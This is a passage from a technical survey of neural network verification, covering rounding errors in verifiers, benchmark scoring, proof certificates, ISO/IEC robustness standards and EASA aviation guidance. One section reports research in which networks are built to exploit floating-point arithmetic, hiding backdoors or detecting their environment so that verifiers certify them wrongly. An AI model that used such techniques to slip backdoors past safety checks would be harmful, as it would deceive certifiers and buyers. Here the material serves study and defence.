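The second result is 0 because neighbouring double-precision numbers near $10^{17}$ are 16 apart, so $\omega + 1$ rounds back to $\omega$. Every layer of a network adds up many terms, and the order varies between processors and software libraries. The same network file can therefore compute slightly different functions on different machines.

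With ordinary weights the differences are tiny, but they can still invalidate a proof if the network's output is very close to the limit set by the property, or if someone has built the network to magnify them.

### Wrong verdicts from complete verifiers

MIPVerify, the program that Tjeng and colleagues built on mixed-integer programming, is complete in theory. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) looked for cases where it wrongly reported robustness. They trained one network on handwritten digits and another on small colour photographs, and picked 32 images for each that MIPVerify had proved robust. They darkened each image until the program could only just prove robustness. Somewhere in the region around such an image, the correct class scores barely higher than another class, so a rounding error can change the classification.

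PyTorch, a widely used software library, can compute the same convolutional layer in several ways. Jia and Rinard tried five and counted how often they found an image that contradicted the proof:

| Method of computing the layer | Digits, of 32 | Photographs, of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Ordinary processor, default method | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics processor, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
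| Graphics processor, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| Graphics processor, Winograd method | 7 | 25 |

The verdicts were wrong in 82 of 320 cases. The Winograd method, which is faster but has larger rounding errors, accounts for 32 of them. Jia and Rinard deliberately moved every image to the edge of what MIPVerify could prove, so the experiment does not show how often such errors happen by chance. They reject the safeguard of proving robustness for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and claiming it only for 0.09999, because nobody has shown that the error is smaller than the margin.

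CROWN's looser bounds happened to give it some protection. It proved 29 of the 32 original digit images robust, but none of the darkened ones. But when Jia and Rinard designed the network as well as the input, they could contradict CROWN's proofs on all five implementations.

Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, produced a much larger error with a network of a few ReLUs. One unit's largest value is $\omega - \omega + 1$. When the network runs, it adds these terms in the order that gives 1 and sorts its inputs into two classes. MIPVerify passes the problem to an optimisation solver, which may do the arithmetic in another order and lose the 1, making all inputs seem to belong to one class. Zombori and colleagues tried 8,500 settings with each of three solvers, Gurobi, CPLEX and GLPK, and got the wrong verdict every time.

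Zombori and colleagues also showed that such a unit can hide a backdoor (behaviour that someone can trigger later) in a normal digit classifier without affecting the verifier's results. The simplest version is easy to spot because of its huge weights, but they found ways to make it less obvious. Adding a very small random change to the weights defeats this attack, though they expect that others are possible.

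Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce such a network, so the result matters most to a buyer or certification body that receives a network from someone else. Venzke and colleagues also used a mixed-integer solver for their power grid results. Rounding errors would hardly affect a worst-case violation of almost 1,000 MW, but they could affect the proof that no line on the 57-bus grid overloads if a line comes extremely close to its limit.

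### Correct about the theory, wrong about the machine

Outward rounding is the usual remedy for rounding errors inside a verifier. The program rounds lower limits down and upper limits up, so the interval between them contains the exact result. For $(\omega + 1) - \omega$, the addition gives the interval from $\omega$ to $\omega + 16$, and the subtraction gives 0 to 16. This contains both the exact answer, 1, and the computed answer, 0.

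For $(\omega - \omega) + 1$, however, nothing needs rounding, and the interval contains only 1. A verifier that adds in this order correctly bounds the exact sum, but a machine that adds in the other order gets 0, which is outside the bound.

In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity made the general objection that a verifier can be sound for a network in theory but not for the network as deployed. They designed networks that detect features of the machine they run on, such as its numerical precision or order of addition, and change their classification only in a chosen environment. According to the paper, these networks provably mislead every sound verifier the researchers knew of.

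PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, accounts for rounding errors in its own calculations. Users still have to trust its code and know that its bounds cover the way the deployed network computes sums. The protection also slows verification. In the 2026 competition report by Ladner and colleagues, the PyRAT team promises floating-point soundness only on ordinary processors, although the tool can use graphics processors to handle large networks.

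Jia and Rinard therefore suggest that developers of sound verifiers state which implementations their results cover. Switching to the Winograd method, or to a chip with lower precision, can invalidate a guarantee. Bounds that cover every order of addition would avoid part of this problem. In slides, Continental (2026), a supplier to carmakers, announces an algorithm for computing such bounds and two verifiers that use it, and reports that the verifiers can bound the effect of backdoors based on rounding. The work was still unpublished in February 2026.

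Engineers can also change the network so that rounding no longer matters. If every weight and intermediate value is a multiple of a fixed, sufficiently large step, the machine can remove the error completely by rounding each sum to the nearest permitted value. Binarised networks, whose weights are only −1 or 1, are the extreme case. But Jia and Rinard note that researchers have studied the robust training and verification of such networks much less. The traffic-sign networks that no competition tool could prove robust are largely binarised.

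A verifier could also solve the verification problem using exact fractions, but Jia and Rinard doubted that this would be fast enough. The proof would also apply only to a network that computes exactly, and they knew of no deep learning library that supported exact arithmetic.

### Planted counterexamples

Verifiers also contain ordinary programming errors, which are hard to notice. If one tool reports a proof of a difficult property that no other tool can decide, nobody knows whether the proof is right.

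*SoundnessBench* (2024) tests verifiers on properties known to be false, so a verifier that reports "proved" for any of them must be wrong. Its networks are trained to have counterexamples that the usual search methods do not find. The benchmark exposed bugs in several leading verifiers.

The 2025 competition included 50 such problems. According to Kaulen and colleagues, α,β-CROWN found a counterexample for every one. NeuralSAT found 30 and reported 12 false proofs, while CORA found none and reported 18 false proofs. α,β-CROWN's perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because its developers proposed the benchmark, and the benchmark's description states that every property is false. In 2026 the developers extended the benchmark to 60 problems on two networks, and the new description omits that statement.

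### One counterexample, two machines

In 2025 the competition's organisers first noticed that a counterexample could violate a property on one machine but not on another, because the machines rounded differently.

The organizers therefore scored the competition twice. The first scoring accepted only counterexamples that violated the property exactly, and the second allowed a tolerance of 0.000001. The table shows how many answers they judged incorrect on the 2,699 problems in the main ranking, including violations that a tool reported without a counterexample.

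| Tool | Zero tolerance | Tolerance of 0.000001 | Source of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | sentence classifiers |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | SoundnessBench |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | photographs in 100 classes |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | SoundnessBench |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | indoor object recognition |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | – |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | – |

The tools gave the same answers in both scorings. The difference is that the tolerance lets more counterexamples count against a reported proof.

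The clearest example is SobolBox, which samples a network's inputs, searches for the highest and lowest outputs, and reports "proved" if none of the outputs it finds breaks the property. The organisers counted 55 of its answers as wrong at zero tolerance and 437 with the tolerance. The whole increase came from the sentence classifiers, where SobolBox missed hundreds of violations that other tools found and its count of wrong answers rose from 21 to 403. Its other 34 errors, 33 of them on networks built from logic puzzles, appear in both totals.

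The lower figure makes the tool look better than it is. At zero tolerance, the organisers credited SobolBox with 795 proofs and α,β-CROWN with 647 counterexamples on the 1,080 sentence problems, so they must have credited contradictory answers on at least 362 of them. Evidently a counterexample that only just failed the exact check could still earn points without counting against the opposing tool. The 30 false proofs on SoundnessBench also earned points at zero tolerance, although the correct answers were known. Kaulen and colleagues plan to explore using known answers.

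NNV's 19 errors came from a benchmark on which it had reported proofs for 190 of the 200 problems. Its probabilistic mode for large networks may explain the errors. With the tolerance, its score on that benchmark fell from the maximum to zero, which lowered it one place in the overall ranking.

The higher count may also include correct proofs, because allowing a tolerance tests a slightly stricter property, which can be false even when the original is true. PyRAT's two disputed proofs may be correct for the exact network even if the network breaks the property by less than a millionth when it runs. A zero in the table means only that no accepted counterexample contradicted the tool. nnenum has a zero in both columns, although Zombori and colleagues point out that its developers deliberately gave up reliable arithmetic for speed.

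The organisers changed the rule in 2026. According to Ladner and colleagues, the input must now lie exactly within the region, and the organisers run the network on an ordinary processor with fixed software versions. If the output breaks the property exactly, the counterexample counts in full and can prove another tool wrong. If the output falls short of breaking the property by at most 0.0001, the tool gets its points, but the organisers do not penalise a tool that reported a proof, so two opposite answers can still both earn points. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise and acknowledge that very close cases may still depend on details of the arithmetic.

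Some developers build checks into their tools. ACT runs the network on sample inputs and compares the results with its own bounds. Any output outside those bounds reveals a bug, but the check misses errors that the samples don't expose. Another entrant, Agate, had a late bug that made its counterexamples invalid. The organisers could detect invalid counterexamples by running the network, but they had no such check for a reported proof.

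### Certificates for a reported proof

A proof certificate gives a separate program enough information to check a "proved" answer without repeating the search. Take the claim that the two-unit network's output is at most 2.5, where both inputs lie between −1 and 1. A certificate could look like this:

| Case | What the checker adds up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First unit off | $y \le (x_1 - x_2)/2 + 1$, half of $x_1 \le 1$, half of $-x_2 \le 1$ | $y \le 2$ |
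| First unit on, second off | $y = x_1 + x_2$, $x_1 \le 1$, $x_2 \le 1$ | $y \le 2$ |
| Both units on | $y = 2x_1$, twice $x_1 \le 1$ | $y \le 2$ |

The checker confirms that the three cases cover every possibility, that each inequality follows from the network or the input region, and that the sums are right. These checks do not depend on how the verifier chose the cases or the multipliers. Farkas' lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution.

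Isac, Barrett, Zhang and Katz added such certificates to Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, in 2022. On the aircraft collision avoidance networks, Marabou could produce them in almost all cases with little extra computing time. In 2025, Elboher and colleagues extended the method to cases where the verifier first replaces the network with a simpler one. Their certificate has one part for the simpler network and another showing that the replacement was valid. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer also published work on generating and checking such proofs that year.

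With a certificate, a reader no longer has to trust the verifier but must still trust the checker and the translation of the network and property into equations. The certificate also describes the network in exact arithmetic, so rounding in the deployed network can still violate the property. The main drawback is size, because the certificate needs an entry for every case the verifier had to consider. Kaulen and colleagues describe requiring certificates in the competition as a longer-term goal.

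The checker can have bugs too. Marabou's original checker was a C++ program that used floating-point numbers. Desmartin and colleagues (2025) wrote a new one in Imandra, a proof assistant (a program that helps people write mathematical proofs and checks every step). They also used Imandra to prove that whenever their checker accepts a certificate, the property holds. This guarantee still depends on Imandra itself and the translation into equations being correct. The approach requires expert labour and makes checking slower, partly because the exact fractions the new checker uses tend to grow longer with each operation.

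Brucker and Stell (2023) went further and defined the networks themselves in Isabelle, another proof assistant. Keeping a network's definition and the proof about it in one system leaves less room for translation errors, but this approach is practical only for networks much smaller than those the fastest verifiers can handle.

### Proofs about a secret network

A certificate of this kind reveals the network's weights, which a supplier may want to keep secret. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method of convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. A supplier could use one to show a customer that its network is robust around a given input.

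Rounding causes more trouble in zero-knowledge proofs than in ordinary verifiers. These proofs typically use whole numbers in a finite field, where results wrap around after a fixed maximum. Fractions have to be scaled by a fixed factor and rounded to whole numbers, which loses more precision than floating point does. *Azkaban* (Baluta et al., 2026) points out that earlier protocols did not account for this loss, so their certificates could be wrong even if the cryptography was flawless.

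Azkaban performs interval arithmetic inside a zero-knowledge proof and widens the bounds enough to keep them valid despite the lost precision. It includes new methods for weighted sums and division, prevents the non-linear units from leaking private information, and handles both feed-forward and convolutional networks. The best earlier system certified individual fairness, which requires similar people to get similar decisions. Azkaban produces these fairness proofs up to 100 times as fast and works on much larger networks. As far as its developers know, it is also the first system to certify robustness in zero knowledge.

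The customer still has to trust the cryptographic assumptions and the software, and needs some assurance that the hidden network is the one in use. Producing the proof takes far more computation than running the same interval analysis openly. Interval arithmetic is also too loose to prove some true claims, such as the limit of 2.5 for the two-unit network, and running it in zero knowledge does not tighten the bounds.

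## 2021 to 2026: international standards for assessing robustness

A certificate can show that a proof is correct, but not that the proved property is useful. One supplier might call a network "verified" after checking a small range of inputs around a single operating point, while another might use the word only after checking every load pattern that a grid allows. Standards give engineers common terms for such claims and rules for stating them.

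The main series of standards on the subject is ISO/IEC 24029, *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, published by the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. Their members are national standards bodies, which take part in the committees that write the standards and vote on the drafts. The standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

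ISO/IEC published Part 1, which surveys existing ways to assess robustness, in March 2021. It is a technical report, so it gives information but sets no requirements. Part 2 covers formal methods. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), the parent committee, its AI subcommittee agreed in October 2019 to put that project to a vote, and ISO/IEC published the standard in August 2023. ISO/IEC's catalogue lists Part 3, on statistical methods, as under development. ISO/IEC closed the vote on the draft on 28 April 2026.

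### What Part 2 asks engineers to describe

Part 2 starts from the domain, which ISO/IEC defines as the set of possible inputs to a network, characterised by attributes of the environment. For a system that captures faces, the attributes include the size of the face in pixels and how much of it is visible. For a power grid, the attributes could be the loads and generator outputs. A domain is an input region in the sense used so far, but usually a wide one, because it contains every input the network should be able to handle.

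Giving each attribute its own range may still allow physically impossible inputs, as happened on the nine-bus grid. An engineer could exclude them by treating the output of the generator that balances supply and demand as another attribute with its own limits.

ISO/IEC defines a bounded domain as one that contains a finite number of objects, such as all 8-bit colour images of a given size. This definition fits formal verification badly because most proofs treat inputs as real numbers, and even the interval from 0 to 1 contains infinitely many of them. The mismatch does little harm, since a computer can represent only finitely many numbers, but "bounded" does not have its usual mathematical meaning here.

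Part 2 then names four properties that an engineer can check over a domain. The examples in the right-hand column apply them to systems from earlier sections.

| Property | What it concerns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | whether the output stays the same when the inputs change | Does the decision "safe" hold throughout a range of loads? |
| Sensitivity | how much the output varies when the inputs change | How far can a generator setting move if every load changes by 5%? |
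| Relevance | how much each input matters compared with the others | Does the decision depend mainly on wind output? |
| Reachability | whether a system can get into a given set of states | Can the controller let the tank drift more than 2 degrees from its set point? |

A stability question can be closed, such as whether the variation stays under a threshold, or open, such as how large the stable domain is. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis asked both kinds of question about their security classifiers.

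ISO/IEC recommends checking stability for any decision a network makes, but the check only makes sense over a domain where engineers already know that the correct output is the same throughout. A grid security classifier has to give different outputs for secure and insecure states, so stability over its whole input range is the wrong requirement.

Under ISO/IEC's December 2025 draft of Part 3, assessing relevance involves an engineer first working out how strongly each input influences the output, and a person then judging whether the result is acceptable. In the two-unit network, only $x_1$ matters near (0.5, 0), where $y$ equals $2x_1$. Near (0, 1), $y$ equals $x_1 + x_2$, so both inputs matter equally. ISO/IEC warns that the analysis is valid for one input at a time, and that generalising from it amplifies the bias of whoever interprets it.

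Reachability concerns a network in a closed loop. The draft of Part 3 treats it as a variation of stability or sensitivity in which the inputs form a coherent sequence over time instead of being independent.

### Requirements and recommendations

In an ISO standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation, which a user can depart from and still conform. Two of Part 2's requirements bear directly on the proofs described so far:

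- To prove that a network still performs well when its inputs are noisy, an engineer has to state a stability property.
- A stability criterion has to define at least the input values, the output values and the stability property that the engineer expects to hold.

For the toy alarm, the engineer could write that $x_1$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and $x_2$ between −0.1 and 0.1, that the output is "on" or "off", and that it should stay "on". A verifier can prove that the output stays "on" for all of these inputs. Stating only that a network is "99% robust" would not meet the second requirement, because it leaves out the inputs.

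The criterion also has to hold within the domain itself, and ISO/IEC states that a set of examples or the training data cannot replace the domain. This rules out the common shortcut of testing many points and reporting the network as stable between them.

Other rules are only recommendations. The domain description should be sufficient for the system to do its task, the training data should be representative of the data the network will process in service, and the robustness specification should set limits on the attributes. A robustness verifier does not examine the training data, so a proof can succeed for a network trained on data from the wrong grid.

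National bodies voted on the draft of Part 2 between July and October 2022. Several rules changed between that draft, also from ISO/IEC, and the 2023 edition:

| Subject | 2022 draft | 2023 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly defined attributes | necessary for a domain "to be of practical use" | required |
| Comparing the stability of two networks | a fair comparison needs the same task, domain and objective | the same conditions, now required |
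| Sensitivity analysis over a domain | required to prove that a network stays bounded | required if the engineer uses sensitivity analysis for this purpose |
| What a stability check reveals | whether performance "will hold too" | whether performance "can hold too" |

The draft's rule on sensitivity, if taken literally, would have required engineers to do a sensitivity analysis even when a verifier had already proved a limit on the output directly. The final wording leaves the choice of method open. It also changes "will" to "can", which is an improvement because a network can be perfectly stable and still be useless.

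### A method without a pass mark

ISO/IEC states that the purpose of Part 2 is to provide a methodology. The rules on domains and stability set no minimum domain size, no maximum output variation and no required share of test inputs for which a proof must succeed. A supplier could satisfy both listed requirements with a region that extends 0.1% around one operating point. The customer could see how small the region was, but would have to decide alone whether it was large enough.

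The ISO/IEC standard also allows for failed proofs by listing an inconclusive answer as a possible result. The methods it covers are solvers (such as MILP and SMT programs), abstract interpretation, reachability analysis and model checking.

According to ISO/IEC, formal methods can have trouble with scale but still apply to all types of neural network. The second claim is true only in the sense that engineers can try the methods on any type of network. The competition results for the traffic-sign networks show that the methods may not succeed.

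### From design to operation

Part 2 covers the stages of a network's life cycle. During design, the engineer identifies the features that the network recognises and checks how well it separates classes (its separability). During verification and validation, the engineer covers parts of the domain and measures the effect of perturbations. Covering only part of a domain can still be worthwhile, as in Bak and Tran's safety proof for a limited range of aircraft speeds.

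Developers often adapt a network to a particular chip when they deploy it, which can change the network's number format or the software that runs it. According to ISO/IEC's draft of Part 3, Part 2 covers how such changes affect the arithmetic in each operation and the order of operations. Both effects can undermine a proof, as researchers showed with the networks built to exploit rounding errors. An engineer who proves robustness on a development computer therefore has to show that the proof also covers the chip in the plant.

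Once the network is in service, the engineer has to watch for changes in the domain. If a proof covers loads between 60% and 100% of their nominal values, and a new factory raises one load to 110%, the proof no longer covers the grid's normal operation, even though the network has not changed. Part 2 has separate guidance on robustness over the domain of operation and on how robustness changes over time.

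### Statistical tests with thresholds chosen by the user

ISO/IEC's draft of Part 3 requires each organisation to set its own threshold before the assessment, taking account of the task, the domain and existing good practice, and to justify the choice in writing. The network counts as robust if its result is below the threshold.

The result of a robustness assessment can be a drop in performance, a share of failed tests or an estimated probability of failure. For example, a security classifier might correctly classify 98% of normal operating points and 95% of points with added sensor noise. The drop is 3 percentage points, so the classifier passes if the organisation chose a threshold of 5 points and fails if it chose 2.

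Fixing the threshold in advance makes it harder to choose one that the network happens to meet. But an organisation that sets no threshold at the start may set one during development, after measuring baseline performance, which weakens this protection. The draft also recommends using separability analysis and curvature analysis only to compare networks with one another, never as an absolute test.

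ISO/IEC describes one family of statistical methods as not sound but able to explore the entire input space and provide counterexamples. Such methods do not check every point in the space, so they can miss large violations. On the 118-bus grid, an organisation that sampled 100,000 load patterns and allowed generator violations of up to 200 MW would have passed a network whose computed worst-case violation is about five times that limit.

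Sequences are even harder to assess. The draft recommends statistical tests of reachability only when the output space is small enough and the tests include enough sequences, because tests can easily miss dangerous sequences, as Bak and Tran's random simulations did.

Statistical tests work better when the disturbance cannot be expressed as a formula. The draft's examples include background noise in speech, changing light or weather in images, and sensor degradation in connected devices. An organisation has to test each disturbance separately where possible, and also in meaningful combinations. During operation, it has to collect representative data regularly and repeat the assessment, more often where the risk is higher. If the network keeps learning in service, the organisation must test it on both the old and new data distributions.

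### Safety, quality and management standards

The 2025 survey *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* lists Part 2 with more than twenty other ISO/IEC documents on AI, several of which were unfinished at the time.

The documents most closely related to critical infrastructure concern functional safety, which means ensuring that protective equipment works when needed. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469), published in January 2024, covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps design safety functions. The monitor that keeps the heated tank within 1 degree of its set point is a conventional safety function. Because TR 5469 is a technical report, it can describe methods but cannot require proofs.

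The TS 22440 series is meant to add requirements. DIN, the German standards body, says in an undated project notice (*Artificial intelligence - Functional safety and AI systems*) that Part 1 will contain requirements on processes, methods, techniques and architectures, among other things, for use alongside existing functional safety standards. BSI, the British standards body, says the series will apply to all types of AI unless it states otherwise, and will cover how security threats can affect safety. Neither description mentions formal proof. The series is unfinished. ISO/IEC closed the comment period on a committee draft of Part 3, which gives examples of application, on 11 April 2026.

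ISO/IEC 25059, published in 2023, is a quality model for AI systems. It classifies robustness as one aspect of reliability, so engineers can include robustness in a quality plan, but it does not require a proof. ISO/IEC's draft of Part 3 still cited the 2023 edition in December 2025.

ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, is a management standard. *AI at work* (2021), which predates it, describes the standard's aim as recommending how organisations should design, implement and maintain AI management systems. An organisation can meet such a standard through its policies, responsibilities and reviews without proving anything about a network's output. The *Industrial AI Robustness Card* (December 2025), which covers time series models, also cites the 2023 edition.

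None of these documents replaces a file format that different verifiers can read. Researchers maintain VNN-LIB for that purpose, separately from ISO/IEC. On vnn-list, the field's mailing list, Matthew Daggitt asked for comments on version 2.0 in July 2025 and announced its release on 14 December. For the toy alarm, a property file would list the conditions that a counterexample has to meet:

$$0.4 \le x_1 \le 0.6, \qquad -0.1 \le x_2 \le 0.1, \qquad y < 0.5.$$

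A file like this can record most of what Part 2 requires in a stability criterion, and any compatible tool can check it. The format is a technical convention and does not establish whether 0.1 is a sensible distance, so engineers have to justify that number elsewhere.

### Whether the proofs concern the right properties

A sound proof that meets every requirement of Part 2 may still establish the wrong property. In the best-known version of this objection, *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) argued that small, norm-bounded changes rarely match what a real attacker would do. For example, someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign could knock the sign over, which is easier than altering pixels in the camera image.

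The objection also applies to industrial plants. An attacker who can alter a meter reading by 1% can probably alter it by 20%. Accidental faults do not fit a small box either. A stuck meter makes one input badly wrong and leaves the others correct, while the usual box allows small errors in every input at once.

A small box around an input matches ordinary measurement error if its size is based on the accuracy of the instruments. On the nine-bus grid, the standard box allows each input to change by 1% of its range, which is 3 MW for wind and 2 MW for load. If the wind meter is accurate to within 3 MW and the load meter to within 4 MW, this box covers all of the wind meter's error but only half of the load meter's. A box with a different width for each input can cover both, and verifiers handle such boxes just as easily.

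Checking robustness to a stuck meter requires a different region, in which one input can take any value in its range while the others stay near their true values. ISO/IEC gives a similar example for images in Part 2, which is to check whether changing the value of an arbitrary pixel changes the label. For the alarm at (0.5, 0), the output stays at 1 or more whatever $x_2$ reads, so a fault in that meter cannot turn the alarm off. A fault in the other meter can, because the output falls to 0 when $x_1$ reads −1. Retraining cannot make a network reliable if it loses the only reading that carries the necessary information, so a failed proof of this kind may mean that the system needs another sensor.

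Measurement error also changes which answers count as correct. For the grid that is secure up to 60% of wind capacity, a network that switches to "unsafe" at 58% is wrong at a true value of 59%. But if the wind meter can be off by 2 percentage points, a reading of 59% might come from a grid at 61%, so an operator would want the early switch as a margin. The useful property is then one-sided: whenever the grid is insecure, the network must answer "unsafe" for every reading the meter could give.

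Local robustness does not have to involve a norm. Part 2 gives the example of an image of a car that should keep its label when rotated by up to 5 degrees, a change that is easy to picture and that a camera mount could cause. Proofs for realistic networks are still far from covering rotations this large. Five degrees is 20,000 times the camera turn in the 2025 competition's object-recognition benchmark, although turning a camera in a room is not the same operation as rotating a picture.

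The other way to avoid arbitrary small changes is to prove a global property over all physically possible inputs. The 2023 edition of Part 2 still states, as the draft did, that a local guarantee does not extend to other samples. Global proofs remove that limitation and do not assume that an attacker will make only small changes. For instance, the proof that no permitted load pattern overloads a line on the 57-bus grid would apply to malicious and accidental load patterns alike, though it depends on the shortcut that Venzke and colleagues took in computing it.

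A wide input range does not make up for a badly chosen output condition. Bak and Tran showed this when they found that aircraft using the ACAS Xu networks could collide.

Choosing the condition is hard for ordinary software too. In *Specifications Don't Exist*, a June 2025 essay from the formal methods company Galois, Mike Dodds argues that most systems have no precise and coherent specification, and that for many, nobody could write one. The exceptions include compilers, cryptographic libraries and the small cores of operating systems. Their specifications tend to be mathematically clean, easy to reason about and stable when the system changes. They also describe a clear boundary around the system, and designers and users agree on them.

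Some infrastructure requirements meet these criteria well. "No line carries more than its rated power" is clear, and engineers broadly agree on it. It still applies when the operator adds a line, although the equations behind it change. The second ACAS Xu property, roughly "the advice should never be the worst possible one", met the criteria less well, and Katz and colleagues later judged its violations acceptable.

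Dodds also hypothesizes that verification is expensive but not difficult once a good specification exists. Neural networks for power grids fit this hypothesis poorly, because an engineer can write a generator's limit in one line, yet Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues could only loosely bound the worst violation of such limits.

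## 2023 to 2026: what aviation, energy and EU rules ask for

ISO/IEC 24029 is voluntary, so whether a company has to prove anything about a neural network depends on its industry's rules. Aviation has gone further than most industries. Its regulators approve software before it flies, and they have had to decide what could replace the usual evidence when the software is a trained network.

Engineers normally trace each piece of code to a requirement and test until every part of the code has run. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023), a set of slides from the aircraft equipment maker Collins Aerospace, explains why this fails for neural networks. No single weight or layer implements a particular requirement. Full test coverage is also too easy to reach to reveal unintended behaviour, because almost every input passes through the same multiplications and additions.

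### Proofs about worn bearings

In April 2023, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Collins Aerospace published *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA), a report on whether formal methods could fill this gap. According to EASA's summary, its practical example is a neural network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. Maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground, so the network does not control an aircraft in flight.

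The network reads indicators of the bearing's condition over a window of time. Write $x$ for the readings in one window, $x_0$ for a reference window and $f(x)$ for the estimated life. The example has three kinds of property:

- **Robustness:** $|f(x) - f(x_0)| \le \delta$ for every $x$ within $\varepsilon$ of $x_0$. The tolerance $\delta$ is necessary because the output is a number, not a class.
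- **Monotonicity:** if an indicator's values over the window shift towards more wear, the estimated life must not rise.
- **If-then:** if the indicators lie in given ranges, the estimated life must lie in an expected range.

Suppose the estimate for a reference window is 120 hours. A useless network that outputs 120 hours for every input passes the first two checks. It fails the third kind, here an if-then property that requires an estimate of less than 50 hours left for heavily worn bearings.

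Monotonicity usually relates two runs of a network, which makes it harder to verify. Collins avoids this difficulty in the version it contributed to the annual verification competition. Ladner and colleagues describe that version's monotonicity properties as local, with shifts of 5% to 20% from a given point. The network's estimate at that point is known, so a verifier only has to compare one varying output with a constant.

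In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023) wanted to check that the network's properties held for all inputs, but existing tools could not do this efficiently. So they replaced each global property with a set of local ones around the points of the test dataset. Their method combines abstract interpretation, which can prove a property, with simulations that look for a counterexample.

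The results support only the local properties. Kirov and colleagues did not bound the error introduced by replacing a global property with local ones, and left that to future work. Until someone does it, the proofs do not cover inputs between the local regions.

EASA says the project also identified some formal methods as efficient "means of compliance", which are ways to show during certification that a product meets a regulator's objectives. The relevant objectives, from EASA's AI guidance, concern the model's stability and robustness and whether it behaves as intended. The project used statistical methods to assess the quality of the training data. EASA does not recommend any particular tool and says that formal methods still need to scale better before developers can use them widely.

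### EASA's concept paper

EASA published Issue 2 of its *Concept Paper: guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* in March 2024. Level 1 covers AI that assists a person, and Level 2 covers AI that works in a team with one. The paper is meant to give companies an early view of what EASA may expect, and EASA states that it is not yet definitive guidance.

The concept paper uses different vocabulary from most verification research. "Stability" means that small fluctuations such as sensor noise do not disrupt the output, which is close to what researchers call local robustness. "Robustness" means coping with adverse conditions, such as snow or fog in front of a camera, as well as adversarial inputs and inputs from outside the operational design domain, the set of conditions the network is designed for.

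| Objective | What the applicant should do | Place of formal methods |
|---|---|---|
| LM-02 | set acceptable levels for stability and robustness | none mentioned |
| LM-12 | verify the trained model's stability over the whole operational design domain | none mentioned |
| LM-13 | verify the trained model's robustness in adverse conditions | "promising", but apparently limited to local evaluations |
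| IMP-06 | verify that converting the model for its target computer has not harmed its properties | an example of the specific methods that EASA expects to be necessary |
| IMP-09, IMP-10 | verify stability and robustness again on the converted model | none mentioned |

The stability objective covers the whole domain, but EASA considers formal methods limited to local evaluations. That limit applies to camera images, but it is too pessimistic for networks with a few physical inputs. Reluplex had already proved properties of the ACAS Xu networks over wide ranges of speed and distance in 2017.

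EASA also suggests using an optimiser to find adversarial inputs and adding them to the training data, much as Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis did for the nine-bus grid.

Another objective, LM-04, concerns how well a network's performance carries over to new data. Applicants should give a bound on the gap between the error measured in development and the error in operation. One classical bound, which holds with probability at least $1 - \delta$, is

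$$\text{gap} < \sqrt{\frac{d \log(2N/d) + \log(1/\delta)}{N}},$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples and $d$ measures the complexity of the model family. Take $d = 13{,}000$, the number of parameters in an ACAS Xu network, although the right value for such a network is probably higher. With a million examples and $\delta = 0.001$, the gap could be as large as 26 percentage points. Getting it below one point would take about 1.6 billion examples. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too large to be useful for neural networks. Even a tight one would limit only the average error.

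IMP-06 comes closest to requiring a formal proof, but applicants still have a choice of method. Elsewhere in the concept paper, EASA lists formal methods as one of several ways to check that conversion has preserved a model's properties. An applicant could instead analyse the implementation, or run the original and converted models on the same test data and compare the results.

One optimisation that EASA may allow at this stage is the Winograd method for computing convolutions, provided that the applicant confirms it does not affect the network's behaviour beyond agreed tolerances. Comparing test results would be weak evidence of this. Jia and Rinard used the method to contradict proofs of robustness for images very close to a change of class, and an ordinary test set is unlikely to contain such images.

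A proof with a margin can solve the problem. The toy alarm is on when its output is at least 0.5, and the output never falls below 0.8 in the box within 0.1 of the point (0.5, 0). If the converted network's output differs from the original's by at most 0.01 everywhere in that box, the alarm stays on. But someone has to prove the 0.01 limit for the whole box, and test data is not enough to prove it.

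### Which networks could come first

Cofer suggests two starting points for certification. If a failure would have only minor consequences, engineers could treat the network as a black box and test it against its requirements. If the network is simple, with a few well-defined numerical inputs, they could aim for any level of criticality, including functions whose failure could be catastrophic. They would need to show that the network has no unintended behaviour, using formal methods, ordinary mathematical reasoning or extremely dense data. Cofer thinks complex networks, such as those that process images, cannot yet meet these objectives.

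Cofer reports that Collins and Boeing researchers used the verifier Marabou to check a collision avoidance network from Boeing. They found that the aircraft always turned away, as expected, from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. But it did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. In a demonstration with test aircraft, the developers paired the neural network with a runtime monitor and a backup planner.

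The second starting point is less promising for power grids than it looks, because their models have many inputs. Loads and generator settings are well-defined numbers, but the AC power flow benchmark already has up to 402 of them, compared with five inputs for an ACAS Xu network.

### From concept paper to rules

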